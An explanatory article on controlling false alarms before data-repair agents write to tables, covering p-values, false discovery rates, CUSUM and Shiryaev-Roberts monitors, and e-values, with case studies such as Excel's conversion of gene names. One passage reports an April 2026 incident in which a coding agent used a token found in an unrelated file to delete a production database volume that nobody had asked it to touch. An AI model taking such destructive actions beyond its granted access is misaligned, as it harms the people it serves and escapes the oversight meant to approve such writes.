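# False alarm control before autonomous agents take corrective actions on data

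## What an agent decides when it turns an alarm into a write

Companies keep their records in tables that automated pipelines fill at intervals ranging from a few seconds to a day. Those tables feed invoices, reports, forecasts and machine-learning models. Pipelines go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a supplier renaming a column, a job running twice or a warehouse starting to report in another unit. Monitoring software raises an alarm when it detects signs of such a fault. Traditionally, an engineer then finds the cause and repairs the fault. Software agents built on large language models (LLMs) can run queries and call other programs, so they can now attempt the repair too.

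A repair is a write action, or write, in which an agent changes stored data or a deployed model rather than just reading or reporting on it. Suppose an online retailer's agent checks each new batch in the order tables for properties such as row count, share of empty cells and average price. When a check fails, the agent can report the failure and stop, or it can write. It may quarantine the batch (hold it back from everything downstream), overwrite suspect values, delete rows, roll the table back to an earlier version, or retrain the sales forecasting model that learns from the table. Evidence strong enough to justify a report may be far too weak to justify any of these writes.

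### Anomalies, changes and alarms

An anomaly is an observation or batch that does not fit the pattern the monitor treats as normal, such as a single order for 4,000 umbrellas. Drift is a lasting change, sudden or gradual, in the distribution that produces the data, and the change-point is the moment that distribution changes. Anomalies and drift can occur separately. One odd order is an anomaly without drift, while the average basket can decline slowly for months without any single order looking odd.

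A statistical check starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what "nothing has happened" means. For the retailer, it might be that today's batch comes from the same distribution as the batches of the past eight weeks. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.01 or lower will flag about 1% of unchanged batches, which is its false positive rate. An alarm raised when the stream has not changed or the item is normal is a false alarm, and a real change that raises no alarm is a missed change.

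A p-value is calculated on the assumption that nothing has happened, so it cannot by itself give the probability that nothing has happened. That probability also depends on how often things go wrong. People often misread a p-value of 0.01 as a 99% chance that something is wrong.

### Three claims behind one repair

An agent that writes in response to an alarm relies on three separate claims: that the data look unusual, that something has changed, and that the chosen repair is right. A small p-value is evidence that the data look unusual. It is evidence of a change only to the extent that the null hypothesis describes normal business, and it gives almost no information about which repair is right.

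Suppose the retailer's hourly order count doubles on the last Friday before Christmas. Compared with the past eight weeks, the batch has a tiny p-value. More people are shopping, but every record is correct, and a null hypothesis based on previous Decembers would not have been rejected. Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on which null hypothesis the engineers had in mind, so they have good reason to write it down before the monitor runs. Either way, the data need no repair. If the agent quarantines the batch, it holds up real orders, and if it trims the excess, the forecasting model will learn from order counts that are too low.

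Now suppose the count doubles because a job loaded the same batch twice. The same row-count alarm fires. Each row looks ordinary, and duplication leaves every average and proportion unchanged, so the checks on price and empty cells don't fire. The correct write is to delete one copy of each duplicated row. To do that safely, the agent needs an identifier such as an order number, because two customers can buy the same mug at the same price in the same minute. A doubled row count therefore calls for a deletion in this case and no change to the table in the other. The agent can tell the two cases apart by querying for repeated order numbers, but not by setting a stricter threshold on row counts.

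An unannounced change of units is harder to handle. For example, a warehouse may start sending weights in grams instead of kilograms. The data look unusual and something really has changed, at a sharp change-point, but most of the writes the agent could make are still wrong. Deleting the rows or rolling back the table loses valid shipments, and after a rollback the fault returns with the next load. Retraining the shipping-cost model fits it to a column that mixes two units. The right repair is to divide every weight this warehouse sent after the change-point by 1,000, provided the agent has identified the warehouse and the change-point correctly. A factor of 1,000 is at least easy to notice. When a supplier switches its prices from euros to dollars, the numbers may change no more than they would in an ordinary price rise.

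A similar problem occurred in the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database, which collected some dates from British hospitals in the British order and some in the American one. Three hospitals mixed them up. An earlier cleaning script had corrected only single dates that raised an error, such as those with a month above 12, so it missed wrong dates that looked valid, such as 7 April recorded as 4 July. *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability* reports evidence of the cause that was gathered before the repair. Some patients had a recorded death before their admission, and far too many dates fell on the 1st and the 4th of the month. Swapping day and month moves January dates to the 1st and April dates to the 4th, and most of the data had been collected in April 2020 and January 2021. The pipeline then swapped every date in the affected fields at those hospitals, including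 those that had raised no error, since many more records needed repair than had set off the alarm.

The fault may also be in another table. In *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines*, Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026) sort pipeline failures into six classes, including duplicated records, renamed columns and decaying models, and note that the symptom usually appears several steps downstream of the cause. An agent that repairs the table where the alarm went off may therefore be editing an accurate copy of data that was already wrong upstream.

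### Why a small false positive rate is not enough

Even the claim that something is wrong at all is weaker than a 1% false positive rate makes it sound. Let the retailer's agent run 10,000 checks a day, of which 10 meet a real fault. The checks detect 95% of real faults and flag 1% of sound data. On an average day the counts are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
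| No fault | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

Of roughly 109 alarms, 9.5 (about 9%) are true and the other 91% are false. Statisticians call the expected value of the false share the false discovery rate. If the checks are independent, the first false alarm comes after 100 checks on average (the average run length), which takes less than 15 minutes at this pace.

Write π for the share of checks that meet a real fault, d for the detection rate and α for the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are true is then

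πd / (πd + (1 − π)α).

With π at 0.001, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so the share of alarms that are true depends mainly on α, the false positive rate. Better detection barely helps, because even a monitor that caught every fault would be right only 9.1% of the time it raised an alarm. To make half of the alarms true, the retailer would have to lower α to about 0.1%. To make 95% of them true, it would have to lower α to about 0.005%, or one false alarm in 20,000 checks of sound data.

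An easier option is to run a second check on whatever the first one flags. If the second check has the same error rates and errs independently, about 9 true alarms and 1 false one remain. But independence is a strong assumption. Two checks that both depend on the number of orders will both err on the Friday before Christmas, so the second adds almost nothing.

### What a false alarm costs once it can write

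A false alarm that pages an engineer wastes some of the engineer's time, and people who get a hundred a day will start to ignore them, but the data don't change. When the engineer looks at the table, that also serves as a further check, usually a fairly independent one.

If the agent writes on every alarm, that check disappears. Suppose each of the retailer's checks covers one batch and each mistaken write spoils a good one. Before the agent acts, 10 batches in 10,000 are faulty. If it repairs every fault it detects, it still misses half a faulty batch on average and spoils about 100 good ones, which leaves the table with about ten times as many faulty batches as before.

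The damage can then spread to other systems. A purchasing system uses a forecast based on the spoiled batch, and someone orders too little stock. The damage can also distort the range the monitor treats as normal. If the agent keeps deleting high values, the range learned from the remaining data narrows, and more good values fall outside it. Worst of all, an overwrite can remove the evidence of the mistake. The agent chose the new value to fit the expected pattern, so the next check passes. Unless the write went to a staging copy first or someone can roll it back, nothing may be left to show that the old value was right.

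Microsoft Excel has made automatic repairs of this kind to biologists' data for more than twenty years. By default, it converts typed or pasted text that resembles a date into a date. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* lists this as harmful automation and notes that the guess follows the patterns of business and finance. In a list of genes, SEPT2, the symbol for Septin 2, becomes 2-Sep, and MARCH1 becomes 1-Mar. These are false alarms on normal entries, and Excel overwrites the entries at once without telling the user.

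Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues (2004), in *Mistaken Identifiers*, traced the problem to Excel's default settings and counted at least 30 gene names that turn into dates. They reported that the errors had already reached carefully curated public databases. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, screened the supplementary files of 18 journals and found errors in 704 (19.6%) of the 3,597 papers that came with Excel gene lists. Their paper drew plenty of attention but seems to have changed little. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, searched a broader set of genomics articles from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 (30.9%) of 11,117, with no clear decline after 2016. Part of the rise comes from a better search, which also caught gene names that had become five-digit numbers. Excel stores a date as a count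 of days since the start of 1900, so anyone who notices a stray date and reformats the cell as a number makes the original gene name even harder to recognize.

The loss is often permanent. Of the 987 affected files that Ziemann and colleagues confirmed, 166 had no other information, such as an accession number, from which a reader could infer the original name. Sometimes the date alone can't identify the gene, because two names convert to the same date, as MARC1 and MARCH1 both do to Mar-01. In a test on files from June 2022, the repair tool *Gene Updater* corrected 22 of 28 files with date errors and failed on those that contained these ambiguous dates without a gene description beside them.

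*Prevalence and Patterns of Self-Reported Proton Pump Inhibitor Use* describes a survey of patients in Türkiye in which a spreadsheet turned eleven answers into dates. For example, a patient's choice of options 1, 3 and 4, entered as "1.3.4", became 1 March 2004. The researchers worked out a rule that reversed the conversion and applied it to all eleven cells. They could confirm every correction because they had kept the paper questionnaires.

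The gene-name surveys also show that alarms are more reliable when the fault is common. Abeysooriya and colleagues built a scanner that flagged 3,470 papers, and they rejected only 34 after opening all the suspect files by hand. About 99% of the alarms were true, mainly because almost a third of the papers had the fault. Those 34 mistakes among some 7,700 unaffected papers give a false positive rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, and with the same 95% detection, only about 18% of the alarms from the retailer's monitor would be true.

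The remedies came late and from outside the data. The committee that names human genes changed the names that were vulnerable to conversion, so SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1. In 2023, nearly two decades after the first report, Microsoft broadly released a setting that turns the conversion off, as Fifadra announced in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*.

### How far data agents had got by 2026

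An LLM agent has a far wider choice of writes than Excel, which converts data by a fixed rule, but in 2026 most products still did not let an agent make those writes on its own. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades such systems from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 5, where no human is involved. A Level 2 agent uses tools inside a workflow that people have designed. A Level 3 agent designs the workflow itself under supervision, and a Level 4 agent would watch for drift and other problems and act on them without supervision. In February 2026, the paper placed existing systems at Level 2 and the early edge of Level 3, and called fully realised Level 4 agents speculative.

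Eshun and colleagues compared eight commercial platforms from their vendors' documentation in mid-2026 and rated six of them strong at detection but only two strong at automated repair. One of the two was Genie ZeroOps from the data company Databricks, then still in preview. *Introducing Genie ZeroOps* (Aslam, Kats and colleagues) describes it as a background agent that investigates problems and proposes fixes for users to verify. In the company's demonstration (Databricks, *Genie ZeroOps*), the agent tries its fix on a cloned copy of the data and then submits the change for review. *Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?* (Agarwal, Amini and colleagues, 2025) argues for agents that run nearly everything, but still keeps human approval for actions that change the state of the system.

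Test results on data engineering tasks gave reasons for the caution. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 data engineering tasks drawn from production code. The best model in July 2026, GPT 5.5, scored 74.9 out of 100. Results also varied between runs. Hy3 solved about 76% of tasks in at least one of three runs but only 49% in all three. The tasks involved building pipelines to a given specification, which is arguably easier than working out whether a pipeline needs repair.

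An incident in April 2026 shows what can happen when an agent can delete data without approval. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it met a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An explanation that a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of what caused the action. But Abdelwahab, writing for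 Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete anything and that it deleted the volume as a step towards fixing something else.

This agent was not monitoring data, and nothing in either account suggests a false alarm. The credential mismatch was apparently real, but the agent chose the wrong repair, so even a monitor with no false positives would not have prevented the deletion. Crane wrote while the company was running on a three-month-old backup and its customers were piecing together bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data. It also changed its programming interface to delay such deletions by 48 hours instead of carrying them out immediately. Abdelwahab notes that deletions made through its website already had this delay.

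## Run length, false alarm probability and detection delay

Suppose the retailer tests one table once a day at the 5% level, and nothing is wrong with the table. A false alarm then comes every 20 days on average, and the chance of at least one is 51% within the first 14 days and 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, within 30 days. If the agent changes the table after every alarm, these are also its chances of altering sound data.

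Let T be the number of the check on which a monitor first raises an alarm. The average run length (ARL) is the expected value of T when nothing has changed, which is 20 for the daily test. Its reciprocal is the false alarm rate, here one false alarm per 20 checks. The probability of false alarm (PFA) is the chance of a false alarm at any point in the monitor's whole run, so it means little without the duration of that run. For the daily test, the PFA is 5% over one day, 79% over 30 days and 99% over 90.

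A monitor that never raised an alarm would do perfectly on all three measures, so engineers also need a measure of speed. Detection delay is the number of checks from a real change to the alarm. It depends on when the change comes and on what the data happened to look like just before. Lorden proposed in 1971 to take the worst case over both. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, write his measure as the largest value of

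E[(T − ν)⁺ | x₁, …, x_ν]

over every ν, the last check before the change, and over every possible history x₁ to x_ν. The plus sign means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay.

### Fixed limits and running sums

The simplest monitor compares each new value with fixed limits. *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes* (Gordon and Pollak, 1997) traces it to the control charts that Shewhart introduced in 1931. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of a daily figure when nothing is wrong, and let zₙ = (xₙ − μ)/σ be its standardised value on day n. A three-sigma chart raises an alarm when zₙ is above 3 or below −3. With normally distributed data this happens on 0.27% of days, so the ARL is about 370 days. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the daily chance of an alarm becomes 2.28% and the average delay is 44 days. The chart considers each day's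 value separately, so six weeks of slightly high values raise no alarm unless one of them crosses the limit. A rolling z-test on an LLM detector's scores is also a chart of this kind.

Page's cumulative sum (CUSUM), from 1954, adds up the small deviations. To catch a rise, it keeps a running total

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k), with C₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when Cₙ exceeds a threshold h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains why a plain sum won't do: it wanders further and further from zero even when nothing has changed. Subtracting the allowance k pulls the total down in normal times, so only a shift larger than k pushes it up steadily. Resetting a negative total to zero keeps a long quiet spell from building up a deficit that a later change would first have to cancel. A second total, with the sign of zₙ reversed, catches falls, and a two-sided CUSUM runs both.

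The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* applies a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 to 15 simulated values. The mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth value, yet none of the 15 crosses the three-sigma limits. The CUSUM is 0.14 just before the change, then rises to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91. It therefore exceeds h and raises an alarm at the 12th value, the fifth from the changed distribution.

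According to the same chapter, automated factories often let a CUSUM alarm adjust the process directly. They base the size of the adjustment on an estimate of the new mean, calculated from all the values since the CUSUM was last at zero. In the example, those values start with the second one, six values too early, and the estimate is 55.2 when the true mean is about 56.5. Bourazas uses the same last zero to estimate the change-point. An agent that corrected every record from that estimated change-point on would alter six sound records, even though the alarm was true.

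The CUSUM figures below come from *XCHART Statement*, a reference page that the software company SAS published in 1999. The figures for the three-sigma chart come from the textbook chapter. Each figure is the expected number of checks before an alarm.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Three-sigma chart | Two-sided CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | Two-sided CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
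| None (ARL) | 370.4 | 167.7 | 465.4 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 26.6 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

With h = 5, the CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the three-sigma chart and still finds a shift of one standard deviation in about a quarter of the time. The fixed limits are quicker only for shifts of about three standard deviations or more. Moustakides proved in 1986 that, among all monitors with a given ARL, a CUSUM with k equal to half the shift has the shortest delay in Lorden's sense. Bourazas points out that a one-sided three-sigma chart is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, so it is optimal for a shift of six standard deviations. A warehouse's switch from kilograms to grams may well produce a shift that large, but a supplier's switch from euros to dollars probably won't, so the CUSUM is worth the extra effort for the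 supplier's data.

An engineer can set the threshold without a table. For a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5, an approximation by Siegmund that Bourazas gives works out at

ARL ≈ eˣ − x − 1, where x = h + 1.166.

This comes to 169 at h = 4 and 469 at h = 5, within 1% of the tabulated values.

All of these figures depend on successive values being independent, which they seldom are in business data because one busy day tends to follow another. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM with a nominal ARL of 200 has an actual ARL of 38 if half of each day's deviation carries over to the next. The standard remedy is to fit a time series model to normal data and monitor its prediction errors instead of the raw values.

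### Adding up the evidence for every possible change-point

A value has probability density f before the change and g after it. The likelihood ratio Λₙ = g(xₙ)/f(xₙ) is above 1 when the new value xₙ fits g better than f. The product of these ratios from check j to the present measures the evidence that the change came at check j. Apart from a scale factor and the reset at zero, the CUSUM is the logarithm of the largest of these products over all j. For a normal mean that rises by δ standard deviations, log Λₙ equals δ(zₙ − δ/2), so the best allowance is half the shift.

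In the 1960s Shiryaev and Roberts independently proposed adding the products up instead of taking the largest. The sum follows the rule

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁)Λₙ, with R₀ = 0,

and the monitor raises an alarm when Rₙ reaches a threshold A. The 1 in the brackets brings in the newest candidate, a change that begins at the current check.

This sum makes the ARL easy to control. Before a change, Λₙ averages 1, so the sum grows by an average of 1 per check and Rₙ − n has an expected value of zero. Gordon and Pollak build their analysis on this fact. It implies that the sum's expected value at a false alarm equals the ARL, the expected number of checks up to that alarm. The sum must reach A to raise an alarm, so the ARL is at least A. Setting A to 1,000 therefore guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000. This is cautious because the sum usually overshoots the threshold. For a shift of one standard deviation,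 Moustakides and colleagues calculated that A = 560 is enough for an ARL of 1,000.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is optimal for a change that comes late, after the monitor has raised many false alarms and restarted after each one. For a shift of one standard deviation and an ARL of 1,000, its average delay for a late change is 9.6 checks, against 9.8 for a one-sided CUSUM. In Lorden's worst case the CUSUM is faster, with a delay of 10.3 checks against 11.1. The choice matters more for small shifts. At a tenth of a standard deviation, Shiryaev–Roberts takes 194 checks to detect a late change and the CUSUM takes 206, while in the worst case they take 299 and 243. In *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity*, Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay (2012) found Shiryaev–Roberts quicker at detecting a faint attack in real network traffic and recommended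 it for that use. Many false alarms before the real one may be acceptable when an analyst reviews each, but they are much less acceptable when an agent has written to the data after every one, so Lorden's measure seems the better guide for writes.

Both formulas need f and g, and the retailer knows neither exactly. Gordon and Pollak showed that a version of the Shiryaev–Roberts sum that doesn't use the initial mean has nearly the same ARL as the original when the threshold is high. E-detectors, a more recent family of monitors, also add up evidence over candidate change-points but can work under weaker assumptions about f and g.

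### What a longer run length costs in delay

Raising the threshold lengthens the ARL and the delay together, and how much delay it costs depends on how clear the change is. Moustakides and colleagues calculated the worst-case delay, in checks, of a one-sided CUSUM designed for the shift in question:

| Shift (standard deviations) | ARL of 100 | ARL of 1,000 | ARL of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 14.8 |
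| 0.5 | 14.4 | 30.6 | 48.6 |
| 0.1 | 56.5 | 243.0 | 605.2 |
| 0.01 | 94.4 | 818.6 | 5,636.5 |

Strict false alarm control adds little delay when the change is clear. In the first row, each tenfold reduction in the false alarm rate adds about 4.5 checks, close to the theoretical value. When the ARL is long, the delay grows roughly as log(ARL)/I, where log is the natural logarithm and I is the average of log Λₙ after the change, which measures the evidence each check contributes. For a normal shift of δ standard deviations, I is δ²/2, so at δ = 1 a tenfold longer ARL should add 2.3/0.5, or 4.6 checks.

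Halving the shift cuts I to a quarter, so each tenfold increase in ARL adds four times as many checks to the detection delay. For very small shifts, the logarithmic rule does not yet apply at these run lengths. In the last row, a monitor with an ARL of 1,000 takes 819 checks to detect a real change, almost as many as it takes to raise a false alarm. No threshold can fix this, but larger batches can, because the average of 100 times as many independent records has a tenth of the standard deviation, which makes the same shift ten times as large in relative terms.

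Bounding the PFA over an endless run is a different matter. A monitor with a constant threshold and a finite ARL will raise a false alarm sooner or later, so its PFA tends to 1 as the run goes on. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, therefore let the CUSUM threshold rise with the number of checks n. To keep the PFA below a chosen level ε, they set it at

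log(ζ(r)nʳ/ε),

where r is any number above 1 and ζ(r) is the sum 1 + 1/2ʳ + 1/3ʳ + … . A candidate change-point at check j then uses up at most ε/(ζ(r)jʳ) of the permitted error, and these shares add up to ε however long the run lasts.

With r = 2, a PFA of 1% and a shift of one standard deviation, the threshold is 5.1 at the first check, 18.9 at the thousandth and 32.7 at the millionth. After the change, the CUSUM rises by about 0.5 per check, so detection takes roughly 38 checks if the change comes around the thousandth check and 65 if it comes around the millionth. With a constant threshold of 5, detection takes about ten checks.

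Some growth in delay is unavoidable. Huang and Veeravalli proved that if a monitor keeps the PFA below a fixed level over N checks, the delay it can guarantee with a given high probability grows at least in proportion to log N, so no bound on the worst-case delay is possible over an endless run. But the growth is slow, and the retailer can stop it by setting a PFA for each quarter instead of for all time.

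Not knowing the mean before a shift can be a bigger problem. Huang and Veeravalli also give a guarantee for this case, assuming only that the data have no heavy tails. For a PFA of 1% over 10,000 checks and a shift of one standard deviation, their formula requires about 1,200 checks of unchanged data first and then allows a detection delay of about 1,200 more. The constants in such proofs are conservative, so actual delays should be shorter. Still, a monitor on a new table has little data for estimating the mean, so its agent probably shouldn't write to the table yet.

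### False alarms that an average hides

A monitor with an ARL of 1,000 checks often raises a false alarm well before check 1,000. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* (Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre, 2019) notes that, with a high constant threshold and independent data, the time to the first false alarm is approximately exponential. The chance of a false alarm in the next 100 checks is therefore about the same however long the monitor has already run without one. For an ARL of 1,000, that chance is 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or about 10%, and about half of all runs end in a false alarm before check 700.

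False alarms can also cluster at the start of monitoring without lowering the average run length (ARL) much. After a repair, an engineer may want a more sensitive monitor for a while in case the repair failed, so Lucas and Crosier suggested starting the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero. With h = 5, according to the textbook chapter, this cuts the delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 checks to 6.35 and lowers the ARL only from 465 to 430. However, a total that starts halfway to the threshold either reaches it within a few checks or falls back to zero and continues as an ordinary run. For the average to drop by 7.5%, roughly 7.5% of runs must end in a false alarm almost at once. An agent that checked its own repairs this way would raise a false alarm after about one in 13 successful repairs, and might then repair the data again.

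Kuhn and colleagues found a milder form of the problem when they simulated a CUSUM with a constant threshold and no head start. The false alarm rate was too high in the early checks and fell later, so the run as a whole still met its limit. A very long ARL doesn't rule out early false alarms either. A monitor that raised a false alarm on the first day in 99% of runs and never raised one in the other 1% would have an infinite ARL.

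Kuhn and colleagues propose two stricter criteria. The first bounds the PFA over a stated number of checks:

P(T ≤ N) ≤ ε.

Keeping the PFA over N checks to at most ε guarantees an ARL of at least N(1 − ε), but an ARL that long doesn't guarantee the PFA. If false alarms are memoryless, keeping the PFA over 1,000 checks to 1% requires an ARL of about 100,000, not 990. By the logarithmic rule, raising the ARL from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about nine checks to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation.

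The second criterion limits the chance of a false alarm at every single check, given that none has come before:

P(T = n | T ≥ n) ≤ ε′.

This prevents false alarms from clustering at the start, though for a CUSUM it requires a threshold that changes as data accumulate. An engineer can satisfy both criteria by dividing the total false alarm probability equally among the checks, so 1% over 1,000 checks allows about 0.001% each. Kuhn and colleagues give approximations for such thresholds. In their simulations with normal data, some of these gave false alarm rates slightly above the target, so it is worth simulating the chosen threshold before any agent acts on it.

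The right measure for a monitor that can write depends on how much harm one false write does. Releasing a wrongly quarantined batch takes about the same effort each time, so the yearly effort depends on the number of false alarms, and the ARL is a good enough guide to that. If a single false deletion would be unacceptable, the engineer needs the probability of even one, which means a PFA over a stated period, with the limit per check added so that the risk isn't concentrated just after a start. The period has to include restarts. If a monitor has a PFA of 1% per run and restarts after each of 20 real faults in a year, its chance of at least one false write that year is about 18%. When a monitor watches many streams at once, a finite ARL also conflicts with control of the false discovery rate.

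### Five drift detectors over 30 days without drift

Many teams run drift detectors at default settings and never calculate the ARL. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, July 2026) tested five common detectors. Each compared a daily batch with a fixed reference sample from Adult Income, a standard dataset with 14 columns of census-type data. For 30 days the batches came from the same distribution as the reference, so any alarm was false. In a separate experiment, Singh gradually shifted the age column by 5 to 20 years over ten days.

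The population stability index (PSI), which banks use widely in credit scoring, sorts values into bins and adds up (p − q) log(p/q), where p and q are a bin's shares in the new batch and in the reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all columns jointly. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new rows from reference rows and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds. The table gives averages over five random seeds. The detection rate is the share of drift days on which the detector raised an alarm.

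| Detector | False alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | False alarm days out of 30, batches of 200 | Detection rate, 10-year shift | Detection rate, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 66% | 84% |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 68% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 48% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

With batches of 50 rows, the PSI raised a false alarm every day because its threshold does not adjust for batch size. Singh used ten bins and the usual industry threshold of 0.2. With ten bins, chance alone gives the PSI an expected value of about 9/n for a batch of n rows, which is 0.18 at n = 50 and 0.045 at n = 200. The false alarms stopped at 300 rows and above. An agent that retrained a model after each alarm at 50 rows would have done so unnecessarily 30 times in 30 days.

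A count of false alarms means little without a detection rate. MMD raised hardly any false alarms, but it also missed every shift, including one of 20 years. The KS test did best overall. It took two days on average to detect the 20-year shift but more than seven to detect a five-year shift, and it raised an alarm on only 30% of days during the five-year shift.

These results come from one dataset, with drift in one column. The KS false alarm counts are also oddly low. A single test at the 5% level should raise 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 uncorrected tests, one per column, should raise many more, yet Singh reports no more than 0.4 at any batch size and does not explain the gap. Singh also says that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms, but the counts in the paper's tables are identical with and without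 the correction for all three detectors that had one. The evidence against using the PSI on small batches is strong enough to hold despite these problems, but the ranking of the other detectors may not hold.

Five seeds of 30 days total only 150 days, so the KS test's figures of 0.4 and 0.2 represent two false alarms and one. One alarm in 150 days gives a 95% confidence interval for the ARL of about 27 to 5,900 days. Measuring an ARL of 1,000 days to within about 20% would take about 100 false alarms, or 100,000 days of unchanged data. In practice, an ARL that long has to be estimated by simulation or guaranteed mathematically.

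## Evidence that stays valid under constant checking

The retailer's agent can check an order table after each new row. Suppose it counts invalid rows, such as orders with no price or an impossible date. Normally at most 1% of rows are invalid, and the engineers worry about a fault that would raise the rate to 5%. The agent needs a measure of evidence that it can check after each row and act on at any time, even if it picks that time because the data look bad.

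### Repeated looks at a p-value

An ordinary p-value doesn't stay valid under constant checking. After n rows, it is the chance of finding at least as many invalid rows as the agent has found if the true rate is 1%. If the engineers decide beforehand to look once, after 100 rows, a threshold of 0.05 keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%. If the agent instead recalculates the p-value after every row and acts the first time it is 0.05 or lower, the chance of a false alarm is about 11% within 100 rows and 22% within 1,000. A single invalid row among the first five is enough to make the agent act.

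The p-value goes up and down as rows arrive, and the agent acts on its lowest point. Each calculation reuses all the earlier rows, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly than with a fresh sample each time, but it still approaches 100% if the agent never stops checking. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) lists reusing an offline test at each time step among the common pitfalls of online monitoring. Engineers can plan a fixed number of checks and make each one stricter, but then the agent has to keep to the plan.

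### Betting against "nothing has changed"

An e-value, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) defines it, is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The easiest way to understand it is as the result of a bet. The agent starts with one unit of imaginary capital. Before each row arrives, it stakes about 4% of its capital on the row being invalid, at odds of 99 to 1, which are fair odds for a 1% event. An invalid row then multiplies the capital by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and a valid row multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

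0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1,

so the agent can't expect to gain. If the rate is below 1%, it should expect to lose.

If the rate has risen to 5%, the bet pays. The natural logarithm of the capital then grows by an average of

0.05 × log 5 + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.99) = 0.0413

per row. At that pace, the capital reaches 1,000 after about 167 rows and one million after about 335. The last invalid row usually carries it past the threshold, which adds about 15 rows to each figure.

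The running capital is an e-process. Its expected value is at most 1 whenever the agent stops, even if the agent looks at the data to decide when to stop. One example of a stopping rule in *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) is to stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the same rule that invalidates the p-value.

A sequence of e-values doesn't necessarily stay valid under constant checking. Suppose an agent scores each row separately, giving 100 to an invalid row and 0 to a valid one. If 1% of rows are invalid, each score has an expected value of 1, so each is an e-value. But an agent that waits for the first invalid row will always stop at a score of 100. Multiplying the results of successive fair bets avoids this problem because the agent has to carry its losses forward.

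Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns this into a limit on false alarms. If nothing has changed, an e-process E satisfies

P(Eₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the agent stops when its capital first reaches 1/α, and let p be the chance that this ever happens. The agent ends with at least 1/α with probability p and at least zero otherwise, so its expected capital is at least p/α. That expected value can't exceed 1, so p is at most α.

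A threshold of 1,000 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 0.1%, and a threshold of one million limits it to one in a million, however often the agent checks. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid. For invalid rows, making the guarantee a thousand times stricter requires about 167 more rows. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses the same rule to monitor whether a deployed model's predicted probabilities still match what happens.

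### E-values, p-values, likelihood ratios and probabilities

Large e-values and small p-values both count against the null hypothesis. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid, if cautious, p-value, but the reciprocal of a p-value is not an e-value, because its expected value is infinite when nothing has changed. Converting a p-value to an e-value therefore has to give up a lot of apparent evidence. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) mentions a conversion that turns a p-value of p into an e-value of 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of only 5, and a p-value of one in a million becomes 500.

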